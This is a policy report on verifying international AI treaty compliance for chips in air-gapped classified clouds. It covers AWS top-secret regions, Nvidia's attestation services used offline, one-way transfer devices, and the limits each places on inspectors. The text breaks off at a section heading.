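# Verifying AI chips inside air-gapped classified clouds

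## Why chip reporting and air-gapped clouds conflict

Several proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would use the chips that train and run AI models to help verify that states comply. Each chip would report its identity and the software it runs to an outside party, or would slow down unless that party renewed its permission to operate. Both methods ordinarily require a network connection to the chip. But governments also use AI chips for secret work, some of it in top-secret regions, which are groups of data centers that a cloud company operates for government customers doing top-secret work. These regions are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks.

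Suppose a treaty requires every large AI cluster to answer a challenge once a day. Each morning the inspecting party, meaning the other state or the international body that wants proof of compliance, sends every chip a nonce, which is a random number that nobody could have known the day before. The chip puts the nonce into a short report on itself, signs the report with a key stored in its circuits, and returns it. One of the clusters is air-gapped and belongs to the defense ministry of the host state, the state whose chips are being checked. The air gap keeps the nonce from reaching the chips and any signed report from leaving, so the inspecting party gets no response and cannot tell whether the cluster is complying or cheating.

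A treaty could count a failure to report as a breach. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, point to nuclear non-proliferation, where a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation. Under that rule, every classified cluster would be in breach from the first day. The treaty could instead exempt classified clusters, but then any state that wanted to break the rules could do so in those clusters.

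### What the chips would do

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean anything that raises one party's confidence that another is following the rules, which mostly means catching violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for signs of a violation that are reliable and that appear before the violator has gained a meaningful lead. The second paper lists ten methods. A state can use five of them, including satellite images and energy monitoring, without the other side's consent. Three more require the host state to let inspectors in. The last two depend on special hardware, with one using chips that track their own location and the other using chips that automatically send a notice when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose.

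Chips of this kind would rely on attestation, a report signed with a key held in the chip that states which chip it is and what settings and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) it runs. A verifier, which is a piece of software or a service, checks the signature and compares the firmware with an approved version. It may also run a revocation check to find out whether anyone has withdrawn the key or its certificate since it was issued. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) explains that processors and network chips in data centers can already prove in this way that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. It proposes extending the method to a whole data center, with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls, so that outsiders could confirm how the site is set up and what it is running. The components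 exist but have not been combined into a unified system, and nobody has yet written the standards that an agreement could cite.

A licensed chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid permit, and the issuer can make renewal conditional on seeing the chip's record.

States have practical reasons to want hardware to help with verification. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers to count the chips and set up cameras, as Scher and Thiergart describe, but Wasil and colleagues expect governments to object to such visits on grounds of privacy and sovereignty. Remote attestation needs no visit, and a chip that attests to its location may reveal only the general area. Security features inside the chip also have direct access to the code and data, while every other method has to infer from outside what the chip has computed.

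Chip reports are vulnerable because the host state owns the chips and can take its time attacking them. If its engineers extract a chip's private key, they can forge that chip's reports. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to hold against such an opponent, and mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chips, and four million of Nvidia's H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. These doubts about chip evidence apply with or without an air gap.

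### Six layers of verification, and which need a connection

Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One relies on security features inside the AI chips. Another taps the links between chips or servers and compares the traffic with the work that the host state has declared. A third uses analog sensors, such as power meters, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing, and re-runs samples of that work on trusted machines. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence activities. These three could start soon, though it is unclear how much they would catch. The three technical layers probably need much more research before they can resist circumvention.

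The paper does not rank the layers by their need for a network, but its designs imply the following.

| Layer | Needs a live outside connection? | What has to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Only in some versions, such as surprise challenges with fast replies | Signed reports and certificates |
| Network taps | No | Samples of traffic, or findings from analysis on site |
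| Analog sensors | No | Readings, or findings from analysis on site |
| Whistleblower programs | No | Staff, or inspectors who meet them in person |
| Interviews | No | Staff, or the interviewers |
| National intelligence | No | Nothing that the host state has agreed to release |

A treaty requires the monitoring firmware to be present all the time, but a chip that passes an occasional check may run something else in between. A surprise challenge at a random moment, with a fast reply required, leaves the host state little time to swap the firmware back. If the challenge has to travel by courier, the host gets days of notice. Baker and colleagues list surprise challenges as an option but add in a footnote that the idea "may be incompatible with a security air gap".

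The other proposed options work better without a network. A counter inside the chip could record every clock cycle it spends without approved firmware. Chips could store certificates of their work, or a count of them, and provide these at the next visit together with the inspecting party's nonce. Electricity meters could show that a machine had run without interruption. All of these produce evidence on site and leave open how it reaches the inspecting party.

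### What each side wants

The inspecting party wants assurance of four things: that the chips are the genuine, declared devices (identity); that a report describes the chip now or after a known date (freshness); that the host state has left no chip or activity out of its reports (completeness); and that the work obeyed the rules, for instance that no training run went over an agreed size.

Attestation works well for verifying a chip's identity and, when the challenge contains a nonce, the report's freshness. It does much less for completeness, because a chip that the host state never declared sends no report. Baker and colleagues divide completeness into two problems, undeclared work on known clusters and undeclared clusters, and warn that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, if the checks would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden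 cluster only three times in ten, a host state determined to cheat would hide a cluster, and the system would catch it about three times in ten.

The host state wants to prevent secrets from leaking and outsiders from sabotaging its military computers. The secrets include the trained models, the code, and what the military uses them for. Even a report that both sides have approved for release could leak some of this through a covert channel, a way to hide extra information inside the approved data. Sabotage is possible because whoever can withhold a license can slow a military's computers in a crisis, and a monitoring device could contain a hidden switch.

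An air gap guards against both data leaks and remote commands, and designers of verification equipment recommend it for the same reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet so that they cannot easily send data to the inspecting party, and so that the inspecting party cannot easily send a command to many of them at once. A host state that refuses to connect its classified cloud may therefore be hiding only ordinary military secrets. Without a connection, the inspecting party mainly loses up-to-date information, and completeness is as hard to verify as before.

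### An example region and three workarounds

A hypothetical top-secret region with 100,000 AI chips illustrates the scale of the problem. Its contact interval, the time between occasions when data may cross the boundary for verification, is 90 days. Challenging every chip daily over a network would produce nine million signed reports in that time, compared with 100,000 from a single round at each contact.

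The example region can do 216 million chip-hours of work between two contacts. Baker and colleagues call AI development large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. A twentieth of the region's chips, or 5,000, could meet that definition by running for the whole interval, which would use 10.8 million chip-hours. Such a run could begin the day after one contact and finish before the next. Good records inside the region might still expose it afterwards, but if a violation began at a random moment, it would take 45 days on average before any evidence of it could leave. That delay is poorly suited to the early warning that Wasil and colleagues ask for.

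There are three ways to work around the missing connection, and they can be combined.

Offline attestation is the least disruptive option. The verifier runs inside the boundary, and staff carry in the certificates and lists of withdrawn keys that it needs. In the example region, those lists could be up to 90 days old, so a chip with a recently withdrawn key might still pass. Staff can also carry in offline licenses, which are signed files that each let one chip do a set amount of work. These measures can satisfy someone inside the region, but the inspecting party is outside and must trust the host state to report the result truthfully.

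Evidence can leave an air-gapped cloud through periodic physical export. At each contact, the host state releases data on a drive or through a one-way transfer device (also called a data diode), which lets data cross a security boundary in only one direction. Raw traffic is hard to export this way because of its volume. A tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, or nearly 778,000 drives in one contact interval. Raw traffic also contains the information the host state wants to protect, so the exported data has to be small and easy to review. One candidate is a hash commitment, which is a short fingerprint of a record. The host state hands over the fingerprint now, and it exposes any later change to the record.

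The remaining workaround is for a go-between, a body cleared by the host state, to check chips inside the boundary and report limited findings outside it. The go-between could examine far more than any data export would contain, but the inspecting party would have to trust people whom the host state chose or at least approved. Nuclear arms control has dealt for decades with the related problem of foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, partly by having host representatives accompany them at all times.

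### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty requires AI chips to report to a foreign state or an international body. The United States has a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls it a "nonbinding accord". On December 3, the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord sets no penalty for missing a date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).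 The auditors will work for the companies and review the safety of models, not inspect chips in a military cloud on behalf of a foreign party.

After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments both announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). An incident channel lets one side tell the other that something has gone wrong, but it gives neither side a way to check.

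Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. Anyone trying to verify such a promise would soon need to examine classified systems, many of which are probably air-gapped.

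Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examined what the two countries could and could not verify together, and argued that verification might widen the range of risks on which they can cooperate. However, Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that most of the verification methods they surveyed would need years of research and development before anyone could use them.

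## Amazon's top-secret regions: what can enter and leave

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has run air-gapped data centers for the US government since 2014. They grew out of a 2013 contract, reportedly worth $600 million, to copy AWS's public cloud platform into a secured site for the CIA and other intelligence agencies (AWSInsider, *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks*, 2017). Amazon describes the resulting region, Top Secret-East, as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. In 2017, AWS added a region for the lower classification level, Secret. It later opened Top Secret-West at a separate location so that agencies could spread their work over two regions (ITPro, *AWS launches its second Top Secret region*). AWS opened Secret-West in October 2025 (AWS, 2025).

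In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction to start in 2026. The plan covers three types of region. GovCloud, which dates from 2011, handles sensitive but unclassified work, and customers can reach it over the internet. The Secret regions are for users with access to a secret-level government network, as Nextgov's *Classified cloud now an option for federal agencies* (2017) reported when the first one opened. *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, from heise online, describes only the Top Secret regions as air-gapped. Amazon has not said how it will divide the 1.3 gigawatts among the three, so that figure is an upper limit for the new top-secret capacity.

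AWS appears not to have published how much capacity it has built. At the end of June 2026, Dave Levy, who heads its public-sector business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts a goal (Washington Technology, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, 2026). Demand is growing. Amazon is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 to move work onto its cloud, and defense contractors can now run their own classified work there. The same week, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, opened an AWS cloud for Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). Restricted Data is the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. The agency will also use this cloud for AI research, so inspectors who wanted to examine that research would be asking for access to a system that handles weapons secrets.

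### Chips and models

AWS announces new chips and models one type of region at a time, and it has announced the least about the top-secret regions. Nvidia's H100 chip became available in the Secret cloud in August 2024 (AWS, 2024), and the newer B200 became available in GovCloud in May 2026 (AWS, 2026). There seems to be no public list of the AI chips in the top-secret regions, although Amazon's expansion plan includes Nvidia hardware and Amazon's own Trainium chips.

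The models follow a similar pattern. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available in the Top Secret cloud in January 2025 through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. That November, AWS added the newer Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and two Amazon models to the Secret-East region (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025)). GovCloud had Claude Fable 5.1 by September 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026). AWS also offers models from Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in GovCloud.

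The classified lists are probably out of date. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. OpenAI agreed in March to sell its models through AWS for classified work, as Sriram reported for Reuters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official who said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by September 10. Classified systems can therefore change most of their models in about seven months, even when air-gapped, so a treaty declaration that listed the models in a region would need frequent updates.

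### How many chips a megawatt supports

A region's electricity supply gives a rough idea of how many AI chips it could hold. Nvidia rates its DGX B200, a server with eight B200 chips, at up to 14.3 kilowatts. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the server's other parts. If cooling and power losses add a fifth, each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, and one megawatt supports about 466 chips.

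| Power | B200 chips it supports | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 11 megawatts | 5,000 | The 90-day training run described earlier for the example region |
| 50–100 megawatts | 23,000–47,000 | A typical large data center, by heise online's figure |
| 130 megawatts | 61,000 | A tenth of Amazon's plan |
| 215 megawatts | 100,000 | The example region |
| 1,300 megawatts | 606,000 | Amazon's whole plan |

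These counts could easily be off by a third. Newer Nvidia chips draw more power, Trainium chips draw less, and some of the electricity will go to storage and ordinary supercomputing.

Even the smallest entry in the table is large enough to matter. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that rate, 5,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A state could do more than three times that much training between two contacts, using less than 1% of the power in Amazon's plan. Exempting classified clusters would create a loophole at least that large.

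### Keeping a sealed region running

AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, with cleared US citizens on duty around the clock. Customers can still connect their own networks to the cloud through dedicated lines that AWS offers from suitable government sites. The boundary therefore surrounds a group of connected top-secret systems, including the region. This matters for completeness because a host state could move work from a declared region to an undeclared machine elsewhere on the same networks without any data crossing the boundary.

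AWS runs the Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which governs how intelligence agencies approve computer systems, and Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AWS does not publish its procedures for these regions, but the catalog and common practice at isolated sites show roughly how the procedures must work.

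**Software updates.** Staff download an update on an outside network, scan it, and carry or transmit it into the region. Under the NIST catalog, operators should test updates before installing them and accept certain software only if it has an approved digital signature. These steps delay every update, so a security fix that reaches the public cloud overnight may take much longer to reach a sealed region.

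A server inside the region cannot use a public service to check whether a certificate is still valid. The region needs its own certificate authority. Its lists of revoked outside certificates go out of date between deliveries, as do the lists used for chip attestation.

The catalog calls for operators to check system clocks against an authoritative source. A sealed site can use a satellite receiver, which transmits nothing, or its own atomic clock. The host state controls the clocks in either case, so a time stamp alone cannot prove to an inspector that a log entry is recent.

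**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained model. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive or can cross a ten-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes. An air gap therefore does little to slow the arrival of new models, and the approval process probably takes far longer than the transfer.

People face stricter limits than files. Under the NIST catalog, maintenance workers without the right clearance need an escort. A stricter version, which agencies can adopt for sensitive systems, also requires staff to wipe the machine's working memory and disconnect its disks before such a worker begins. If a treaty inspector came in under that rule, staff would first remove most of the evidence. Another optional control lets cleared foreign nationals maintain a classified system only if an allied government owns it or shares in owning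 and running it. A treaty with a rival would need an exception or inspectors cleared by the host state.

Failed equipment also tends to stay inside. The catalog requires operators to sanitize storage media before they leave the organization's control, and the National Security Agency's destruction manual tells agencies to grind solid-state drives into particles of about two millimeters. Most of an AI accelerator's memory empties when the power goes off, but its circuit board carries permanent memory for firmware, so a cautious agency might destroy the whole board.

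Destroying failed chips would complicate any treaty that counted chips. If 2% of the chips in the example region failed each year, staff would remove about 500 in every 90-day contact interval. The inspecting party would have to decide whether to believe that all 500 had gone into the grinder, because a chip recorded as destroyed could instead be running in a hidden cluster. Staff could keep the failed boards in sealed storage until the next visit, but the host state might object to leaving parts that might contain secrets intact for that long.

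### One-way transfer devices and data guards

Staff can carry data across the boundary on discs or send it through special equipment. *Cross-Domain Solutions with AWS* (AWS, 2024) describes two types of this equipment. A one-way transfer device commonly uses a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end cannot emit light, so no data can travel back. A data guard allows traffic in both directions and inspects all of it against rules written for that installation. It is typically a hardened server with a separate network card for each side.

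AWS also offers Diode, a service that moves files and compiled code between clouds at different security levels. As of December 2020, its only purpose was to control data flowing into the classified regions on behalf of the US government. AWS now marks the web version of its guide, *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?*, as a historical reference, so the service may have changed since. Mohseni (2025) reports in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that the Defense Information Systems Agency gained approval to use an AWS system for transfers between its unclassified and secret software-development environments. Staff had often burned CDs by hand to make these transfers.

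A region that receives files through a one-way device is technically connected to the outside, and this could help a treaty a little. The inspecting party could send in a new nonce each day, and the chips could sign a reply that day and store it until the next contact. But a stored reply would not prove that the chip had signed it on the day the nonce arrived. The host state could let 90 nonces pile up, load the approved firmware on the last day, and have every chip answer all of them at once.

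The inspecting party would also have trouble installing its own equipment. AWS does not let customers place their hardware in its data centers, a policy it presents as part of its commitment to security. A treaty monitor would need an exception, or AWS would have to supply the device. If AWS supplied it, the inspecting party would want a way to examine it before trusting it.

### Why moving data out is harder

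The main danger in bringing a file into a secret system is that it may contain malicious code. Staff can scan the file, test it on an isolated machine and wipe that machine if something goes wrong. A file that leaves may contain a secret, which nobody can take back once an outsider has read it. Agencies therefore have people review outgoing files in addition to running technical checks.

Suppose a chip in the example region logs one line a day with its serial number, firmware version and hours of operation. The line might reach an analyst at an unclassified desk through the following steps, though agencies differ in the details.

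1. Software on the server copies the line into a central log. The log is part of a top-secret system, so staff treat the line as top secret until someone has reviewed it.
2. An engineer exports the line to a plain text file with a fixed layout and requests its release.
3. A reviewer compares each field with the agency's classification guide. The serial number may be harmless. The hours could show how busy the agency was on a particular day.
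4. A filter scans for viruses, forbidden words and hidden content, and checks that the file has exactly the expected layout. AWS explains that such systems block a transfer if anything in it looks suspicious or unfamiliar.
5. An official with release authority approves the file. It then crosses through an outward-facing one-way device or guard, or a courier takes it out on a disc.
6. Staff on the unclassified side scan the file again and deliver it to the analyst.

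If the reviewer in the third step finds that a field is classified, the engineer can remove it or ask to have it declassified. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, only the official who classified the information, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with delegated authority can declassify it. Nuclear weapons data falls under the Atomic Energy Act instead, so a log from the nuclear agency's cloud could need a decision under that law.

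This process is manageable for one line, but the example region would produce nine million lines in 90 days. Even at one second per line, review would take 2,500 hours, or full-time work for about five people over those 90 days. The file itself would be under a gigabyte, so reviewers' time would limit the transfer long before the link's capacity did.

The lines could also be classified as a set, because the same executive order allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that merits protection. Nine million harmless lines could show that half the region suddenly became busy a week before a military operation. The host state could hide the timing by releasing only one total for the whole interval. But that would also hide a 5,000-chip training run among the region's other work, and the inspecting party wants the log in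 large part to find such runs.

Digital signatures fit poorly into such a review. Some filters rewrite a file to remove hidden content, and even a small change invalidates a signature over the original. A signature also looks like random characters, so a reviewer cannot tell by reading it whether someone has used it as a covert channel. A hash commitment raises the same worry, although a reviewer can at least recompute the hash from the records inside. A treaty would need to settle the exact file layout early, because AWS warns that changing a transfer system's rules after approval can be cumbersome.

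### Microsoft, Google and Oracle

The CIA chose Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM alongside AWS for its C2E cloud contract in 2020. Microsoft opened a top-secret cloud in 2021, and in 2024 it installed an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for intelligence agencies. Oracle sells cloud regions with no internet connection. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud as racks and software that customers can install in their own buildings and run without ever contacting Google. US classification rules apply to all of these systems, so the choice of company should make little difference to which information may leave, but it does affect who controls the equipment at the boundary. An agency that hosts Google's racks on its own premises can decide who operates them and which transfer devices to attach. A treaty monitor might be easier to install there than in an AWS data center, but no outside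 cloud company would be on site to notice if someone tampered with the monitor.

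## Nvidia's attestation service used without a network

Amazon's plan for its government regions includes Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia runs a service that checks signed reports from its chips. Customers use it before sending private data or a valuable model to a machine someone else operates. It is probably the closest working system to the chip reporting that a treaty would need, although Nvidia built it for cloud customers, not inspectors.

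The service is part of confidential computing, a set of features that keep the operator of a computer from reading or altering the work on it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a separation between whoever runs the chip, whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. The attestation reports that come with these features would matter a great deal to a treaty, but the secrecy would matter little, because in a classified region the host state would both run the chips and control the data.

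### How one check works

Each chip leaves the factory with its own private key and a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia signs that certificate with a higher-level key, certifies the higher-level key in turn, and so on up to a root certificate. A verifier that holds a copy of the root can check this whole chain without a network.

To start a check, the verifier generates a 32-byte nonce. Software on the server passes it to a small control processor inside the GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells). That processor sends back the nonce and a set of measurements, all signed with the chip's key. The measurements are fingerprints of the firmware and other software in use.

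According to a user on Nvidia's developer forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the verifier next checks the certificate chain and the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that Nvidia publishes for its genuine software. One set of reference values covers the driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU, and another covers the firmware that starts the chip. Nvidia signs the files containing these values, so the verifier has to check their certificates too.

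The verifier also checks whether any certificate involved has been revoked. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using the device or software and replace it if Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the chip's chain. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a certificate that the company has only put on hold produces a warning.

The result is a signed verdict. Intel (2026), whose own attestation service can check Nvidia chips, has published a sample. The sample gives one overall true-or-false result, followed by details for each chip, such as whether its debugging functions are off. One request can cover eight chips, so the example region would need 12,500 requests to check all 100,000 of its chips.

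The sample verdict contains no information about the work the chips have done. A genuine B200 running Nvidia's ordinary firmware would pass even while training a forbidden model. Learning anything about training runs under a treaty would require special firmware that limits or records the chip's work, and someone would have to publish reference values for that firmware.

### The three online services

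Nvidia splits the checking among three online services. The table uses the definitions in Nvidia's license terms for confidential computing, which the company last changed in September 2026.

| Service | What it contributes | Substitute inside a sealed region |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation (NRAS) | Compares a chip's report with the reference values and returns a signed pass or fail | Verifier software on a local server, without Nvidia's signature on the verdict |
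| Reference values (RIM) | Publishes the known-good states of firmware, drivers and other software | Files that staff carry in |
| Certificate status (OCSP) | Reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown | Stored answers, which go out of date |

Nvidia's *Releases* records that the status service has covered both the H100's certificates and those on its reference values since it opened in July 2023. Nvidia may collect the IP addresses of customers who use its online services, along with the certificates that identify their chips. An intelligence agency might therefore avoid these services even if it had a network connection.

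### What stops working behind an air gap

A sealed region cannot reach any of the three. Nvidia offers a "local" verifier that makes the comparison on the customer's machine, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the verifier still fetches reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's cloud. When one developer ran it on an H200 chip in an air-gapped environment, the request for certificate status timed out and the check failed. Intel's service has a local option for Nvidia chips with the same limit, because it replaces only the call to the remote attestation service.

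Customers often encrypt a model and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes a setup in which verification fails if reference or revocation data is missing or expired. The key is then not released, so the model never starts. The operators of a military system would not want it to go down because a file had expired, and they would be tempted to loosen the attestation requirement.

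Reference values are the easier part to supply offline. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* advises air-gapped customers to store them in advance, and Nvidia's current software tools can read them from local files, according to its *Attestation SDK C++*. A region needs new files only when it installs a new driver or firmware version, and staff can carry them in with the update.

Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, software that stores reference values and certificate status responses on the customer's own premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems and says customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it. The page doesn't state how often the stored data is refreshed.

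The samples that Nvidia and Intel have published show how differently the stored data ages.

| Data | Validity in the published samples | With one delivery every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's certificate | Until the end of the year 9999 | Needs no replacement |
| Certificates on the reference values | Until October and December 2027 | Staff can replace them in good time |
| The status service's own certificate | Three years, to October 2026 | Staff can replace it in good time |
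| An answer about a certificate's status | 24 hours | Out of date for 89 days of the 90 |

The 24-hour figure comes from a sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, and Nvidia may issue answers that stay valid longer to Trust Outpost customers. If it does not, a strict verifier in the example region would reject every chip from the second day on. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows a local store in place of the online service, but one of its tests requires the check to fail when the data has expired.

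An offline verifier also cannot use a nonce to check stored answers. A verifier can include a nonce in its request for certificate status, and Intel's sample verdict records whether the answer contained the same one. Staff fetched the stored answers before the verifier picked its nonce, so the answers cannot contain it.

Nobody seems to have settled how old the stored data may be. A wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, notes that Nvidia's reference-value service sends no instructions on how long to store its data, so each customer's software applies its own rule. *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a request from a user of Nvidia's tools, asks the company to recommend refresh intervals and to say who should control the store, so that nobody can misuse an old revocation list.

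Nvidia's license terms regulate stored data mostly by requiring disclosure. A cloud company that stores Nvidia's output must publish how often it does so and promptly tell its customers about revocations. It also must not block customers from reaching Nvidia's services directly. An air gap blocks that access by design, so a top-secret region presumably needs separate terms.

Daily deliveries of new certificate status responses would solve most of this. Amazon's classified regions can already receive files through a one-way transfer device, so the responses could come in without anything leaving. At about a kilobyte each, the responses for 100,000 chips would take up only 100 megabytes. But Nvidia's service responds to requests about particular certificates, so unless Nvidia supplied the responses in bulk, somebody outside would have to request each chip's status by its certificate number.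 That would put a list of the region's chips on an unclassified computer.

### The owner's trust and the outsider's

The owner of a sealed region mainly worries about counterfeit chips, tampering on the way from the factory, and intruders who alter the firmware. Offline attestation handles these threats well because the owner controls the verifier and the clock and has no reason to deceive itself. The owner can challenge every chip hourly with its own nonces, but it mainly loses access to current revocation data.

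The inspecting party has to worry about the owner. What it can learn depends on what leaves the region.

If only the verdict leaves the site, a list of 100,000 passes is no better evidence than a letter from the defense ministry, because the host state ran the verifier, supplied the reference values and set the rules for passing. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the general framework for remote attestation, warns that the process loses its integrity if an attacker can change the rules or the reference values. Nvidia's signature on the verdict protects a distant customer from this when the service runs online, but offline the verdict is signed by whoever runs the local verifier, which is one reason to give that job to a go-between.

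The original reports, with their certificates, are much better evidence. The host state cannot change a chip's report without breaking the signature. The inspecting party can repeat every check on its own computers, which can get current revocation data over a network. It can also read the source code of the tools, which Nvidia has published under an open-source license. If each report and its certificates took up ten kilobytes, the example region's full set would be one gigabyte.

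The host state has reasons to refuse to share attestation reports, which reveal a lot about a system's internal state. The IETF notes that an attacker who knows a device runs weak firmware can target it more effectively. A full set of reports would give a rival the firmware version of every declared chip in a military cloud. The reviewers would also worry that the signatures could be used as a covert channel.

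A chip could reveal less through anonymous attestation, which proves that a device belongs to a large group without showing which member it is. But the inspecting party wants to know which chip it is. Unless the scheme also showed when the same chip had answered more than once, one chip could answer repeatedly and stand in for others.

Trusting Nvidia itself is a harder problem, because the company decides which keys count as belonging to genuine chips. If China were inspecting an American region, it would have to consider that the US government might press Nvidia, an American company, to certify extra keys that exist only in software. Those keys could sign valid reports for chips that do not exist, without anyone having to break into a real chip. The IETF notes more generally that attackers who compromise the process that installs keys can forge evidence. Inspectors could reduce this risk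 by recording each chip's public key on a first visit and accepting no others afterwards, but that would require the kind of visit that remote attestation was supposed to replace.

### When did the chip sign?

A signature shows who signed a report but not when. RFC 9334 describes three ways to establish the date, and the air gap weakens each of them.

A chip must have signed its reply after the nonce was created and before the reply arrived. Those two times are seconds apart online and 90 days apart in the example region. The measurements in the reply can be older than the nonce. The IETF gives the example of a device that saves its measurements at startup and signs them only once it has a connection and a nonce.

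Timestamps avoid this uncertainty if the clock can be trusted. According to the IETF, many protected areas in processors have no internal clock, so the time they receive cannot be trusted. Intel's sample verdict contains no time reading from the Nvidia chips, and the host state controls the region's other clocks.

**Epoch numbers** show that a report was made after a certain time. A distributor sends everyone a new number at regular intervals, and each report includes the latest one. One number can serve all 100,000 chips, and the inspecting party could send it in every day through an inbound one-way device. The host state would still control delivery inside the boundary. The IETF warns that anyone who can delay these numbers can manipulate a device's sense of time at will, and that protections against lost or reordered numbers do not prevent delays.

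RFC 9334 also suggests a combination that would suit a treaty better. If a chip has a tamper-proof clock that nobody has set to the right time, one exchange of nonces reveals how far off the clock is. An inspector could do this in seconds during a visit, and the chip's timestamps would then be enough to date its reports until the next visit. If a courier carried the nonces, the same exchange could leave the clock uncertain by up to 90 days. Chipmakers would have to add the clock and a power source that keeps it running when the server is off.

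### The example region over 90 days

Suppose a courier carries in 100,000 nonces on day 0, one for each declared chip. At 32 bytes each, they take up 3.2 megabytes. The chips sign their reports at times the host state chooses. On day 90 the courier carries out the signed reports, and the inspecting party finds that they are all valid.

It now knows that each declared chip signed a report sometime in those 90 days and that the measurements in the report matched approved software, but it does not know when each chip signed. If the exercise took an hour, the evidence covers less than 0.05% of the 2,160-hour interval.

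A host state that wanted to cheat could load the approved monitoring firmware on day 0, let every chip respond to the check, and replace the firmware that night. A forbidden training run on 5,000 chips would then have 89 days instead of 90, or 10.68 million chip-hours instead of 10.8 million, so the check would shorten the run by about 1%.

The replies also provide little evidence that the host state has declared all its chips. Each comes from a different key, so 100,000 valid replies show that the state has at least that many genuine chips, assuming that nobody has copied or invented keys. Verifying a treaty that limits computing power requires knowing the largest number of chips the state could have, and undeclared chips send no replies. The replies don't show that the declared chips are in the region either, which requires location checks built on top of attestation.

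In practice, some replies would be missing, because about 500 chips fail in each interval and some of them would fail before replying. If the treaty allowed 500 missing replies per interval without further proof, a state could move up to 2,000 chips a year into a hidden cluster.

### What old revocation data adds

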